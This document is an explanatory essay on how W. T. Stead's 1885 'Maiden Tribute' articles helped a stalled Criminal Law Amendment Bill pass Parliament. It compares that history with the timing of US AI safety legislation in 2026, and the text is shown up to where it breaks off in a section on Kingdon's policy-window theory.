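# The 1885 "Maiden Tribute" exposé and the timing of AI safety laws after a publicised incident

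## What happened in 1885, and why is it compared with AI legislation?

"The Maiden Tribute of Modern Babylon" was a series of four newspaper articles about the sexual exploitation of girls in London. W. T. Stead published it in July 1885 in the *Pall Mall Gazette*, the London evening paper he edited, to get a bill through Parliament. A House of Lords committee had investigated the subject in 1881 and 1882. Its work led to the Criminal Law Amendment Bill, which would raise the age of consent, then 13, and give the police more power over brothels. The Lords sent the bill to the House of Commons in 1883, 1884 and 1885. A minister recalled in Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, that the Commons never reached it in 1883 and did not finish it in 1884. On 4 July 1885, Stead's *Notice to our Readers* warned that ministers were about to abandon the bill again for lack of time, and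 that it was therefore necessary "to open the eyes of the public". The first article came out on Monday 6 July. The Commons passed the bill on 7 August, with the age of consent now at 16, and it became law on 14 August, 39 days after the first article.

The events of 1885 bear on whether one publicised revelation can get a stalled bill passed, and on what conditions. Their order suggests that it can, but order is weak evidence, and people who had watched the whole affair disagreed about the effect of the publicity before the law was in force. On 10 August Earl Granville, a minister in the previous government, told the Lords that it was unfair to call the bill the result of recent publications, because he and his colleagues had resolved to carry it long before. Lord Mount-Temple answered that without the publicity there would have been no prospect of passing it. Both speeches are in Hansard.

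The comparison with AI comes from the situation in the US Congress in September 2026, after incidents in July and September had made AI safety national news. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three bills before the Senate or about to reach it: Kennedy's, a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None had a date for a vote. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window for acting before the November elections had almost closed. Political scientists, following John Kingdon, use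 the term "policy window" for a short period in which a stalled proposal has a real chance of adoption.

As in 1885, there were written proposals, public alarm and little time left on the legislative calendar. But one House of Parliament had already passed the 1885 bill three times, and Stead wrote that both parties admitted the importance of its subject. In Washington, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and reported that President Donald Trump remained opposed to regulation. Stead was also describing harm that had already happened to real children, while much of the harm the AI bills are meant to prevent has not happened yet, and some legislators doubt that it will.

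### Safety bills, frontier models and incidents

An AI safety bill is one meant to reduce serious harm from AI systems, for example by requiring tests or incident reports, or by creating a power to stop a model. A draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 is a good example. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation known as a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. Pre-emption can make a safety bill attractive to companies that would rather face one set of rules than fifty, but it can also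 lose the bill votes from people who think the state rules are better.

Bills of this kind usually apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Legislators need something they can measure, so California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it can become a worse guide to which models are most capable as developers learn to get more ability out of less computing.

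A publicised incident is an accident, misuse, disclosure or resignation involving AI that becomes national news. The difference between an accident and a disclosure matters a good deal for the timing of laws. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In this accident the harm was new, nobody chose the date, and federal investigators had a vehicle and its data to examine. The May 2024 news about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was by contrast a disclosure. Journalists revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, with their vested shares at stake if they refused. Those contracts had been in use well before anyone outside knew of them.

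The Maiden Tribute belongs with the second case because it was an exposé, a published investigation that reveals an existing wrong. The publisher of an exposé therefore has some choice of date, whereas no one can schedule an accident such as a car crash. Stead used that choice openly, announcing his articles two days ahead and naming the bill they were meant to rescue.

A publisher with that freedom still needs readers to believe him, and opponents can attack him instead of the wrong he exposes. On 7 July, after two articles had appeared, an MP asked in the Commons whether those who wrote and published them could face criminal proceedings. According to Hansard, he added that railway bookstalls in London had stopped selling the paper. A committee that included the Archbishop of Canterbury and Cardinal Manning then examined the articles and vouched for their truth, according to History of Parliament's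 *‘Abominable, unutterable, and worse than fables’* (2025). Even so, Stead later served three months in prison for how he had obtained part of his evidence.

### The government that Stead was addressing

William Gladstone was no longer prime minister when Stead's articles appeared, though short retellings of 1885 tend to say that Stead shamed Gladstone's Liberal government into action. On 8 June the Commons had defeated that government by 264 votes to 252 on a budget proposal to raise the duty on beer, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *The Liberal government is unexpectedly defeated in the House of Commons*. Gladstone resigned the next day, and Queen Victoria accepted the resignation on 11 June, as he told the Commons in Hansard. After nearly two weeks of bargaining, the Conservative leader, Lord Salisbury, agreed to take over. Hansard records that he accepted office on 23 June,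 13 days before the first instalment. History of Parliament places his arrival a month before the articles, which is closer to the date of Gladstone's defeat.

The Liberals still held the majority in the Commons, and Salisbury could not call an election because Parliament was redrawing the constituencies. He explained this to the Lords on 25 June, according to Hansard, and said he had taken office only after the Queen urged him to rely on Gladstone's general assurances of cooperation. On 6 July, the day the first article appeared, he said he planned to avoid contentious legislation, pass the necessary measures and end the session as soon as possible. In that speech, also printed in Hansard, the one bill outside routine business that he singled out for support would create a Secretary for Scotland. He did not mention the Criminal Law Amendment Bill. That omission may mean little, since he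 was discussing business in the Lords, which had already dealt with the bill, but little in the speech suggests that he was looking for a difficult measure to adopt.

The change of government makes it hard to tell how much the articles helped the bill. The ministers who found time for it in July and August 1885 were not the ones who had failed to do so in 1883 and 1884. The change also explains why Stead addressed Salisbury's new cabinet so directly, since a government could let the bill die by doing nothing.

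### How a bill passed at Westminster in 1885

A bill went through the same stages in each House. First reading was a formality in which a clerk read out the title and the House ordered the text to be printed. At second reading, members debated and voted on the principle of the bill. In committee, they went through the clauses one at a time and amended them. The House then considered the amended text and took a final vote at third reading. If the second House changed anything, the bill went back to the first, which had to agree to the changes. The last stage was royal assent, a formality in practice because no monarch had refused it since 1708.

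Hansard's *Criminal Law Amendment Bill* records the Lords' second reading of the 1885 bill on 13 April. The Lords gave it a third reading on 1 May, and the Commons began its second reading debate on 22 May but broke off without a vote. The bill was still at that stage when the first article appeared. Because a change of ministers did not end a bill, Salisbury's Home Secretary, Richard Cross, could resume it from where the Liberals had stopped.

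Whether he would do so depended on how much time the Commons had. The whole House normally acted as the committee on a bill like this, so a contested clause could use up an evening that other bills needed. Ministers largely decided what came first. On 20 July an MP asked whether the House might take the committee stage day after day until it was done. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Michael Hicks-Beach, said no, explaining that more than 50 votes on public spending were still outstanding, a tax bill ought to come before this one, and the Home Secretary had duties elsewhere that week. Hansard records this exchange and his promise to take the bill as soon as he could. The committee stage opened ten days later.

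An ordinary MP could ask for parliamentary time but had little power to secure it. The fate of another bill shows how much government support mattered. On 7 August, the day the Commons finished with Stead's bill, an Irish member asked what ministers meant to do about the Lords' amendments to a bill on the election of Poor Law guardians, the local officials who ran poor relief. Both Houses had already considered that bill. Hansard records the reply that there was no hope of finding time for the amendments so late in the session, and that the bill's sponsor might as well withdraw it. The sponsor said he would introduce a new one next session.

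He had to start again because sessions of Parliament usually lasted less than a year, and the prorogation that ended each one wiped out unfinished bills. The Criminal Law Amendment Bill had twice gone back to its first reading for that reason. Today a minister can ask the Commons to carry a government bill over into the next session, though only once and only if the bill began in the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Carrying bills over to another session*. The bill then resumes at the stage it had reached. No public bill was carried over in this way until the 1998–99 session, according to UK Parliament. Hansard records royal assent for the 1885 bill and prorogation on the same day, 14 August, although ministers could have kept Parliament sitting a little longer.

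### How a bill passes in the US Congress

Congress also has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and both must pass the same text. A new bill goes first to a committee, whose chair can leave it there, and most bills get no further. If the committee approves it, the leaders of the majority party decide whether and when the full chamber votes on it.

Bills are harder to pass in the Senate than in the House. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. The slower route normally requires 60 of the 100 senators to vote to close the debate, after which a simple majority passes the bill. One party rarely holds 60 seats, so a contested bill usually needs support from both. Sponsors who cannot get floor time sometimes attach their text to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defence authorisation.

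The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A veto point is a stage or office at which one person or body can stop a bill. By July 1885, the main veto point for Stead's bill was the government's control of Commons time. An AI safety bill in 2026 has to get past committee chairs, the leaders of both chambers, any 41 senators who refuse to end debate, and the president. A public outcry may persuade one of them without persuading the others.

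American bills have longer to pass, because they carry over from one year to the next within a two-year Congress and lapse only when it ends. Elections are held in November of the second year, and the old Congress, including members who have just lost their seats, can keep passing laws until the new one takes over on 3 January. This period is called the lame-duck session. In December 2026, AI bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and members were already discussing what the next Congress would do. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced under a new number.

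## Why did the bill fail to pass between 1881 and June 1885?

The bill grew out of reports of English girls in Belgian brothels, which British consuls had been sending since the 1870s. In late 1880 the government asked a barrister named Snagge to investigate in Brussels and Antwerp. He traced 32 English girls under 21 whom traffickers had taken to Belgium over ten years, and believed they were a small part of the total. The Earl of Dalhousie presented these findings to the House of Lords on 30 May 1881. He explained that English law could not reach the traffickers because their offence was complete only after the girl had left the country. Hansard records that the Lords agreed the same day to set up a select committee to take evidence and report back.

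The Lords named the committee's members on 14 June, including Salisbury, and Earl Cairns, a former Conservative Lord Chancellor, took the chair. The minutes in Hansard list a report from the committee on 26 July 1881. The committee sat again in 1882. There was no bill until 1883, so accounts in which it fails repeatedly from 1881 onwards start from this inquiry.

As a compromise, the committee recommended raising the age of consent to 16. Cairns had wanted 17, while Lord Bramwell, an experienced judge, had preferred 15. The committee also recommended raising the age limit in the law on forcible abduction from 16 to 21. When the Earl of Rosebery presented the first bill on 31 May 1883, he said that it contained everything the committee had recommended except the change to the abduction law, according to Hansard.

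### Three bills in three years

The government brought a version of the bill to the Lords in each of the next three sessions. The dates below come from Hansard.

| Bill | Lords second reading | Lords third reading | Proposed age of consent | Where it stopped in the Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1883 | 18 June | 5 July | 16 | The Commons never considered it |
| 1884 | 3 April | 24 June | 16 | The government withdrew it on 10 July |
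| 1885 | 13 April | 1 May | 15 | The second reading debate broke off on 22 May |

Stead wrote in his notice of 4 July 1885 that the Lords had passed the bill "thrice", while historians usually count two failures in the Commons. The figures are consistent because the bills of 1883 and 1884 had failed and the third was still before the Commons when he wrote. He described it only as "threatened with extinction" for the third time.

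In 1883 the Lords spent much of their time on the age of consent. Some peers wanted 17, but the House kept 16 by 140 votes to 23. According to Hansard, Salisbury opposed the higher age, saying that a "vast mass of silent, tenacious, immovable opinion" stood in the way and that he already expected the bill to meet great difficulties in the Commons. The Lords did not finish with the bill until July, and it did not get far enough in the Commons for those difficulties to arise. Dalhousie said the following spring that it had arrived there too late.

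The 1884 bill was milder. Its most persistent critic, the Earl of Milltown, wanted to send it to another select committee for redrafting. The Lord Chancellor objected to the delay, but Salisbury saw no need to hurry, because the Commons was unlikely to consider the bill for many months (Hansard, 3 April). The Lords did not send the bill to the committee, but still took until 24 June to pass it, by 101 votes to 45.

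On the same day a proposal to lower the age to 15 failed by only 70 votes to 58, according to Hansard. The margin was narrower than the 140 to 23 of the year before, but the two votes were on different questions. In 1883 the choice was between 16 and 17, so peers who disliked any increase had a reason to vote for 16. Milltown, one of the 140, told the House in 1884 that he strongly objected to raising the age at all. The 1884 vote is the better guide to how many peers thought 16 too high.

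Hansard records that Sir William Harcourt, the Liberal Home Secretary, told the Commons on 7 July 1884 that he was "anxious to go on with" the Criminal Law Amendment Bill, and that Gladstone withdrew it three days later, 16 days after the Lords had passed it. The Lords had just blocked Gladstone's Franchise Bill, which would extend the right to vote and had already taken up 26 sittings of the Commons. He decided to recall Parliament in the autumn to pass the Franchise Bill again, and he did not think he could also keep MPs in London through August for other bills. He therefore dropped nine, including the Criminal Law Amendment Bill, which he called "certain to occupy considerable time in debate". Most of the bills he kept had already been through a committee, where members had done most of the work.

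For 1885 the government tried to make the bill easier to pass by lowering the proposed age to 15 and removing a clause on police search warrants. Dalhousie admitted that the lower age would disappoint supporters of the earlier bills, but he hoped it would avoid a fight. According to Hansard, Milltown still called the yearly routine a "solemn farce" and said the bill had no chance in the Commons that year either. At third reading on 1 May, Lord Balfour complained that the government had the Lords pass the bill year after year without taking the opinion of the Commons, which reduced the Lords to a debating society. He said he would try to stop the bill if it came back another year before the Commons had decided on it. His speech, in Hansard, suggests that the Lords could not be relied on to keep passing the bill.

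### Lack of time and lack of interest

History of Parliament attributes the failures of 1883 and 1884 mainly to three pressures on Gladstone's government: franchise reform, the Mahdist uprising in Sudan, and the prospect of war with Russia in 1885. The case is strong for 1884, because Gladstone gave franchise reform as his reason for withdrawing the bill. These pressures explain 1883 less well, since the franchise bill came in 1884 and the Russian crisis in 1885. The simpler explanation for the first failure is that the bill did not arrive until July.

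The government was partly responsible for the bill's failure. It started the bill in the Lords every year, and in 1883 it waited until 31 May to do so. It had good reasons to begin there, since the Lords had held the inquiry and had time to spare. But the Lords argued over the bill for weeks before the Commons received it, and by then the Commons' calendar was full. The third bill reached the Commons more than two months earlier in the year than the first, so it had the best chance of the three.

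Earl Fortescue argued in the Lords in August 1885 that the government had lacked time for the bill because it put other business first. In both 1883 and 1884, he said, the Commons had found time to pass a bill against pigeon shooting, with the government's support. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pigeon bill needed much less debate. A critic counted 17 separate offences created by the 1884 version of the larger bill. Still, the government could have given the larger bill higher priority but did not do so in either session.

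Lord Mount-Temple, who had served on the committee, blamed apathy. He said in the same debate, recorded in Hansard, that the inquiry's evidence had been published in an official volume that dampened public curiosity, and that the Commons had met the bill with indifference and "general dislike". Granville had said earlier in the debate that the Liberal ministers were determined to carry it. Both men had a side to defend, but both may have been right, since Harcourt could want the bill while most MPs cared little about it. The public was more interested than Mount-Temple suggested. Cairns spoke in 1884 of numerous petitions, and Harcourt said in 1885 that people of all classes had written to him from across the country. These petitions and letters had not changed the order in which the Commons took its business.

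### Objections to the age and to the police

Opponents objected to particular clauses of the bill, and hardly anyone in either House defended the trade in girls. Critics of the age of consent clauses mostly feared blackmail, in which a girl who looked older than she was, or someone acting with her, could demand money from a man by threatening to accuse him.

The police clauses worried a wider group, including people who wanted the rest of the bill. The 1884 version let police arrest women for soliciting in the street even if nobody had complained. Opponents said this would tempt officers to take bribes, and that an arrest could ruin an innocent woman before any court heard her case. The Earl of Aberdeen, who supported the bill, predicted that if it was wrecked in the Commons, the police powers would be the cause.

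The objections slowed the bill because each disputed clause took more hours in committee, though they never defeated it in a vote. Opposition and lack of time are therefore hard to separate as causes. In July 1884 Gladstone was looking for bills to drop, and the long debate he expected on this one counted against it.

### Divided campaigners and the Jeffries trial

Pressure for the bill came mainly from the social purity movement, which had campaigned since the 1870s for a higher age of consent and a single standard of sexual morality for men and women. Its members included Alfred Dyer, who publicised trafficking to European brothels, and Ellice Hopkins, who founded the White Cross Army, a working-class purity society. The movement was divided over the bill because it had grown out of Josephine Butler's campaign against the Contagious Diseases Acts.

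Parliament passed the first of the Contagious Diseases Acts in 1864. The Acts let police around certain military bases force women they suspected of prostitution to be examined for venereal disease, and detain those who had it until they were cured. Men faced no such treatment, and Butler's campaign against the Acts gave many middle-class women their first political voice.

The government suspended the Acts in 1883 but left them on the statute book, and some campaigners wanted to use what parliamentary time they could get to repeal them. According to History of Parliament, this disagreement over priorities helped to delay the bill. Ministers had also given the repealers grounds for suspicion. Rosebery recommended the 1883 bill partly because it would let local police keep powers over young girls that the Metropolitan Police had exercised under the Acts. Charles Hopwood, a Liberal MP, later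 argued in the Commons that the bill's clauses on soliciting were a substitute for the Acts, and he moved an amendment that condemned the bill while the Acts remained in force. According to Hansard, nobody would second it. But he moved it on 9 July 1885, three days after Stead's first article, when few MPs would have wanted to be seen obstructing the bill, so the lack of a seconder is poor evidence of how much support he would have had in the spring. The split probably deprived the bill of some of its most experienced advocates, but it does not explain why Gladstone dropped eight other bills on the same day.

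In May 1885 campaigners expected the trial of Mary Jeffries, who kept a brothel for wealthy clients, to produce evidence that would embarrass Parliament into acting. Jeffries unexpectedly pleaded guilty, so the court did not need to hear the witnesses and their evidence never came out. History of Parliament treats Stead's articles as the next attempt to shock Parliament, which the campaigners had been looking for a way to do for some time before he published. The trial had shown them that a defendant could end the disclosures in court by admitting the charge, whereas a newspaper editor could publish regardless of anyone's plea.

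### The debate of 22 May and the fall of the government

The Commons finally began its second reading debate on 22 May 1885. Harcourt had hardly started speaking when someone pointed out that fewer than 40 members were present. A count confirming this would have ended the sitting, but enough members came in to keep it going. Harcourt then said he did not feel bound to the age of 15 and would accept 16 if the House preferred it, so the concession Dalhousie had made to critics in April could already be reversed.

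Most of the speakers who followed supported a second reading. Edward Gibson, a Conservative, was in favour but feared that clause 9, which dealt with soliciting and relied on police evidence, might cause the "shipwreck of the Bill". James Stuart, a Liberal, called the bill "a tiny step in the right direction" and wanted it to treat men and women equally. Another Conservative, Henry Raikes, suggested raising one of the age limits to 16 or even 17, and told Harcourt that he could rely on both parties. Only William Willis rejected the bill outright, arguing that it would create criminals without improving morals. George Cavendish Bentinck, speaking last, protested that the government had brought the bill on when few members were present. According to Hansard, time ran out at ten minutes to seven and the debate stood adjourned.

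Parliament then broke up for the Whitsun holiday. The next day Benjamin Scott, a City of London official who campaigned against the traffic in girls, visited Stead to ask for his help. The Commons had not returned to the bill by 8 June, when MPs defeated the government. Gladstone's resignation removed the ministers who had promised to get the bill passed, and Granville's claim that they would have succeeded cannot be tested.

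The men who replaced them had mixed records on the subject. Salisbury had sat on the select committee and voted for an age of consent of 16 in 1883, but in 1884 he had doubts about attacking brothels on moral grounds when the law had previously treated them only as nuisances. Cross, the new Home Secretary, had once supported 13 when the Commons was considering 14, as opponents of the bill reminded him in July. By the end of June, neither man had given any public sign that he meant to rescue the bill.

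Other business crowded the bill out, and its disputed clauses made it easier to set aside. "Deadlock" is a less accurate description, because it suggests two sides of roughly equal strength, each able to stop the other. Before July 1885 the Commons had not voted on the bill's principle, and the speeches of 22 May suggest that it would have voted in favour. It is less certain that a majority would also have supported an age of consent of 16 or the police powers, because no one had yet asked the Commons to decide on them.

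## What happened between the first article and royal assent?

In his notice of Saturday 4 July 1885, Stead wrote that he had heard ministers thought they could safely drop the bill because the public took no interest in it. He meant to prove them wrong, but he offered to make the case only for those parts of the bill "which are universally admitted to be necessary". The clause on soliciting can hardly have been one of them, since members of both Houses had attacked it. In the articles he went further and opposed giving the police any more power over women in the streets. He wanted the law to punish crimes against girls and leave private vice alone.

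### The investigation and the articles

Stead presented his articles as the report of a "Special and Secret Commission of Inquiry". Despite its official-sounding name, the commission consisted of Stead and people he had recruited. Bramwell Booth of the Salvation Army was one of them, according to *The Maiden Tribute of Modern Babylon*, a page on Attacking the Devil, a website about Stead. The group visited brothels and talked to people in the trade, and Stead arranged the purchase of a girl to show that it could be done. He, Booth and several others later stood trial over the purchase.

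The four instalments described how brothel-keepers and their agents in London tricked, abducted and bought poor girls and supplied them to wealthy men. The Lords committee had described some of the same practices in its official volume of evidence, but Stead wrote for an evening newspaper and broke up his columns with sensational headings.

Stead had promised an instalment on each of the first four days of the week. The first three came out on time, on 6, 7 and 8 July. On Thursday 9 July he instead printed three pieces about the articles and their reception, including one headed "To Our Friends the Enemy", and the fourth instalment followed on Friday. The railway bookstalls refused to sell the paper. According to Attacking the Devil, crowds of newspaper sellers still besieged its office for more copies, and the series became an international sensation within days.

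### The new government adopts the bill

The Commons returned to the bill on 9 July, after three of the four articles had appeared. Cross opened by announcing that the new government had taken up the bill and would give it enough priority to pass it. He based his case on the Lords inquiry and on evidence in his own possession, and did not mention the newspaper. But he said that, judging by what he had found at the Home Office, the public expected the bill to become law and would not be satisfied with a second reading alone. Hansard prints his speech and the debate that followed.

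Other members discussed the articles, though nobody named the paper. Samuel Morley, a Liberal whom Stead had mentioned in one of them, said that people throughout England would read them despite any attempt to stop their circulation. He wanted someone to establish at once whether they were true, and offered to investigate some of the statements with any two of the other men Stead had named. The committee that vouched for the articles later carried out a similar investigation. Henry Broadhurst, a Liberal who sat on a royal commission on housing, compared the editor to a man who cleans out a cesspool and must expect people to avoid him afterwards. He thought such a man deserved the nation's gratitude.

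Broadhurst had less faith in the bill. He blamed the trade on overcrowded rooms and starvation wages, which the bill did not touch, and he could not accept clause 9, on soliciting, under any circumstances. He said he often walked home from the House after midnight and doubted that he could do so safely if the police had such powers.

A second group of critics asked what a new law would add. Arthur Elliot, another Liberal, asked why the police did not enforce the existing law against brothels. Hopwood said that procuring a girl under 21 by false pretences already carried two years in prison, and asked whether anyone had been prosecuted for it. No minister gave him an example. This was a good reason to expect little from the clauses on procuring, but it did not apply to the whole bill. W. E. Forster, a former Liberal minister, replied that as he understood it no existing law could stop anyone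 taking girls abroad for prostitution, and that the bill would also protect children not yet covered by the law.

Benjamin Ackers, a Conservative, gave the most revealing speech. He urged the House to pass the second reading without further discussion, because otherwise people might think that the Commons cared less than the Lords and the country about stopping the trade. Yet he thought that the Lords report did not support any of the arguments for the bill, and he expected parts of the bill to make matters worse. He had not read the articles, because he understood that the paper was not a proper one to read. Only Charles Warton, a Conservative barrister, said he opposed the bill "root and branch". He complained that the Leader of the House had let it proceed as if it were uncontentious.

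At the end of the debate, Cross said it was very likely that the whole bill could not pass that session, because some parts were complicated and he had doubts about others. He proposed scheduling the committee stage for the following Tuesday, 14 July. Nobody seconded Hopwood's amendment, and the House then agreed to the second reading without a vote. This was three days after the first article, and the first time the House had passed the bill at this stage.

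### Three weeks of waiting

The committee did not meet on Tuesday 14 July. The day before, Harcourt had asked from the opposition side when the House would take up the bill. According to Hansard, Hicks-Beach replied that education spending would come first on Tuesday and that the government would take the bill on the "earliest possible day".

On Tuesday the Chancellor explained that ministers also had the Medical Relief Bill waiting. It would stop people losing the vote for accepting medical treatment under the poor law, and it mattered to both parties with a general election due later in the year. A long sitting the night before had pushed it back to Thursday. James Stuart, the Liberal who in May had called the Criminal Law Amendment Bill a tiny step, asked for a date, but Hicks-Beach could not give one. He promised only that the government would publish its amendments in time for the House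 to consider them. Hopwood interjected "And the country?" before the exchange ended in Hansard.

On 20 July Hicks-Beach refused to take the bill's committee stage day after day until it was finished. Two days later Stuart put the same request to Cross, who said he was anxious to press on but could promise nothing until the House had dealt with the Medical Relief Bill and probably army spending. When another member asked about the next day's business, Cross thought it better to wait and see how far the House got with the Irish estimates (Hansard, 22 July).

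The delay ended once the financial business was nearly complete. On 30 July the Commons gave a first reading to the Appropriation Bill, which turned the year's spending votes into law, and Hansard lists the committee stage of the Criminal Law Amendment Bill on the same day. The bill had waited for three of the five and a half weeks between the first article and royal assent. The outcry may have secured it a place on the government's list in July, but ministers still put financial business first.

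The campaign outside Parliament grew during those weeks, and its demands went beyond the bill. Stuart told the Commons at the end of July that most of the petitions and memorials on the subject asked for an age of consent of 18, and that many of those that mentioned 16 said "sixteen at least". Another member had a telegram from a meeting of 4,000 people who wanted 21. Samuel Smith, a Liberal from Liverpool, had received many resolutions from public meetings calling for offenders to be flogged. Hansard records all three speeches. The speakers wanted a stricter bill and had reason to stress their support, but Cross, who was trying to hold the age at 16, also said that public feeling had probably gone much further than legislators should.

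### The committee stage, 30 July to 3 August

On 30 July, before the committee stage began, Hopwood tried once more to stop the bill, moving an amendment that opposed legislating in a hurry and called for an inquiry first. The Spectator treated him respectfully, noting that he had drafted the last Act for the protection of children and got it through the House. It was harder on Cross, whose short speech it found too rhetorical about what any law could do for the purity of homes. The obvious weakness in Hopwood's request was that the Lords had already spent parts of two years on an inquiry, though it was more reasonable if he meant an inquiry into the newer claims in the press. The House went into committee that night anyway.

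The committee soon slowed down. Members spent several hours of the first evening on clause 3, which made it an offence to procure a woman by threats, and they were still debating it when they resumed on 31 July. Hopwood argued that such threats already amounted to rape, so a jury might now convict a rapist of a lesser offence. Harcourt answered that some threats, such as a former lover's threat to expose a woman to her husband, did not amount to rape in law but still deserved punishment. Hopwood withdrew his amendment after Cross suggested dealing with the point in another clause.

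Members then turned to punishments. H. H. Fowler, a Liberal, proposed letting judges order flogging for the gravest offences against young children. Cross warned the committee not to "legislate in a panic", but said he would vote for the proposal. Sir Farrer Herschell, Gladstone's former Solicitor General, opposed it. Many people believed that flogging had ended garotting, a form of violent street robbery, but he cited official figures to show that the crime had already declined before Parliament introduced the penalty. The committee rejected Fowler's amendment, as The Spectator reported the following week.

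The Lords had set the age of consent in the bill at 15. John Simon, a Liberal barrister, moved to raise it to 16. He had first thought of proposing 18 but believed 16 had a much better chance. Cross accepted 16 for the government and defended it with marriage figures from five years of records. Only 37 girls had married under 16, he said, while 100 had married at 16, about 2,000 at 17 and 7,000 at 18. He concluded that the great gap lay before 16 and that girls below that age needed protection. The numbers printed in Hansard do not fit his argument very well, since the largest proportional jump comes at 17.

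Stuart wanted the age of consent set at 18. He read out a letter Gladstone had written to him that day, in which the former prime minister said he would have been glad if the government had chosen 18. A year earlier Gladstone had dropped a bill that proposed 16. Stuart answered the charge that members were giving in to clamour by saying that many of them had wanted 18 long before the clamour began, when they had no reasonable hope of getting even 16. Harcourt opposed the higher age, arguing that a girl of 17 or 18 could easily pass for 20 and that the danger of blackmail would be greater. Hopwood asked why ministers had changed their minds and whether they had consulted the judges who would try these cases, but got no reply.

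The committee removed the word "fifteen" without a vote and then inserted "sixteen" by 179 votes to 71. The 71 were probably a mixed group, since Stuart had announced that he would vote against 16 in order to get a higher figure, while Hopwood had argued against any increase. The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many members thought 16 too high. The Commons had never faced the question of whether to accept 16 before July, and the vote showed that a large majority of those present would accept it, as the Lords committee had recommended three years earlier.

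The bill kept a defence for men who had reasonable cause to believe a girl was over the age limit. Simon moved to remove it. Albert Grey, a Liberal who agreed with him, said every defendant would use it. Harcourt thought it was essential protection against families who lied about a daughter's age. When the chairman ruled that the defence should stay, Grey and Stuart protested that they had called for a vote, but the chairman said he had not heard them.

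The committee finished on Monday 3 August, according to Hansard. It had taken three sittings, spread over five days.

### The last votes in the Commons

The House began to consider the amended bill on 6 August. According to Hansard, Cross opened with a new clause against detaining women in brothels. Late that night, Henry Labouchere added a clause on sexual acts between men, which was unrelated to the bill's original purpose, according to LGBT History UK's *Labouchere Amendment of 1885*. When the debate resumed the next day, ministers had put the bill first on the day's business, ahead of their own bill to help Irish tenants buy land.

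The main recorded votes on 31 July and 7 August were on particular amendments, and Hansard gives the figures for 7 August.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Admit the unsworn evidence of a young child | 120 | 123 |
| 31 July | Let courts have boys up to 16 whipped instead of imprisoned | 204 | 24 |
| 31 July | Set the age of consent at 16 | 179 | 71 |
| 7 August | Treat alcohol like drugs when someone uses it to overpower a woman | 40 | 90 |
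| 7 August | Punish anyone who brings a woman into a brothel without telling her what it is | 49 | 71 |
| 7 August | Make judges consider overcrowded housing when sentencing boys | 20 | 63 |
| 7 August | Allow the defence that the girl was a prostitute | 11 | 82 |
| 7 August | Let senior police officers authorise a search when no magistrate is available | 23 | 87 |
| 7 August | Raise the maximum prison term for a second brothel-keeping offence to four months | 80 | 29 |

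The House had more than 600 members, but 250 voted on the age of consent, and no vote on 7 August drew more than 130. Many MPs had already left London. Later that night, in a debate on an Irish pensions bill, Labouchere said that the House was now "the rump of Parliament" and that ministers were pushing bills through after the Appropriation Bill, against all the rules. Even with attendance this low, the bill's opponents did not have control, and an amendment to exempt men whose victims were prostitutes got only 11 votes.

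The remaining members also rejected some proposals that would have made the bill stricter. They voted down the wider offences on alcohol and on luring women into brothels, mostly because speakers feared false accusations, and they refused to let the police bypass the magistrates. Instead of a magistrate on the spot, Cross offered to have London's magistrates publish their names and addresses so that a parent could find one quickly.

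The House reversed its position on children's evidence within a week. On 31 July, Samuel Smith's proposal to admit it failed by three votes. Cross had opposed it, saying that so large a change in the law needed much longer consideration than the committee could give it. By 7 August, he had asked the Lord Advocate, the government's senior lawyer for Scotland, how a similar rule worked there and learned that it caused no difficulty. The House then agreed without a vote to admit children's evidence if other evidence supported it.

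Hopwood tried one last time to slow the bill down, proposing that the Act should not take effect until 1 January 1886. The government saw no reason to let these crimes go unpunished through the winter, and the House rejected the proposal. After the House had worked through the amendments, Cross asked for the third reading immediately. The House agreed without a vote, as it had at second reading, so the Commons never held a recorded vote on the bill as a whole.

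The bill returned to the House of Lords before the House adjourned at a quarter to one in the morning. The Lords ordered the Commons' amendments to be printed and, according to Hansard, scheduled their consideration for Monday 10 August, which left peers a weekend to read them. Royal assent followed on Friday 14 August. The new law was chapter 69 of the session's Acts. UK Parliament's *Criminal Law Amendment Act 1885* gives its full title, which lists its purposes as the protection of women and girls, the suppression of brothels, "and other purposes".

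## What makes a policy window open and close?

The Criminal Law Amendment Bill that the Commons gave a second reading on 9 July 1885 had the same text as the bill they had left unfinished on 22 May. In the seven weeks between, the ministers had changed, and so had public attention to the subject. The political scientist John Kingdon built a theory around changes of this kind in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his multiple streams framework, policy changes when a problem that officials recognise, a proposal specialists have already worked out, and favourable politics come together at the same time. A policy window is the short period in which someone can join the three. Kingdon's evidence was 240 interviews and a collection of documents on US health and transport policy (Cairney and Jones, 2016, *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*).

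### From the garbage can to three streams

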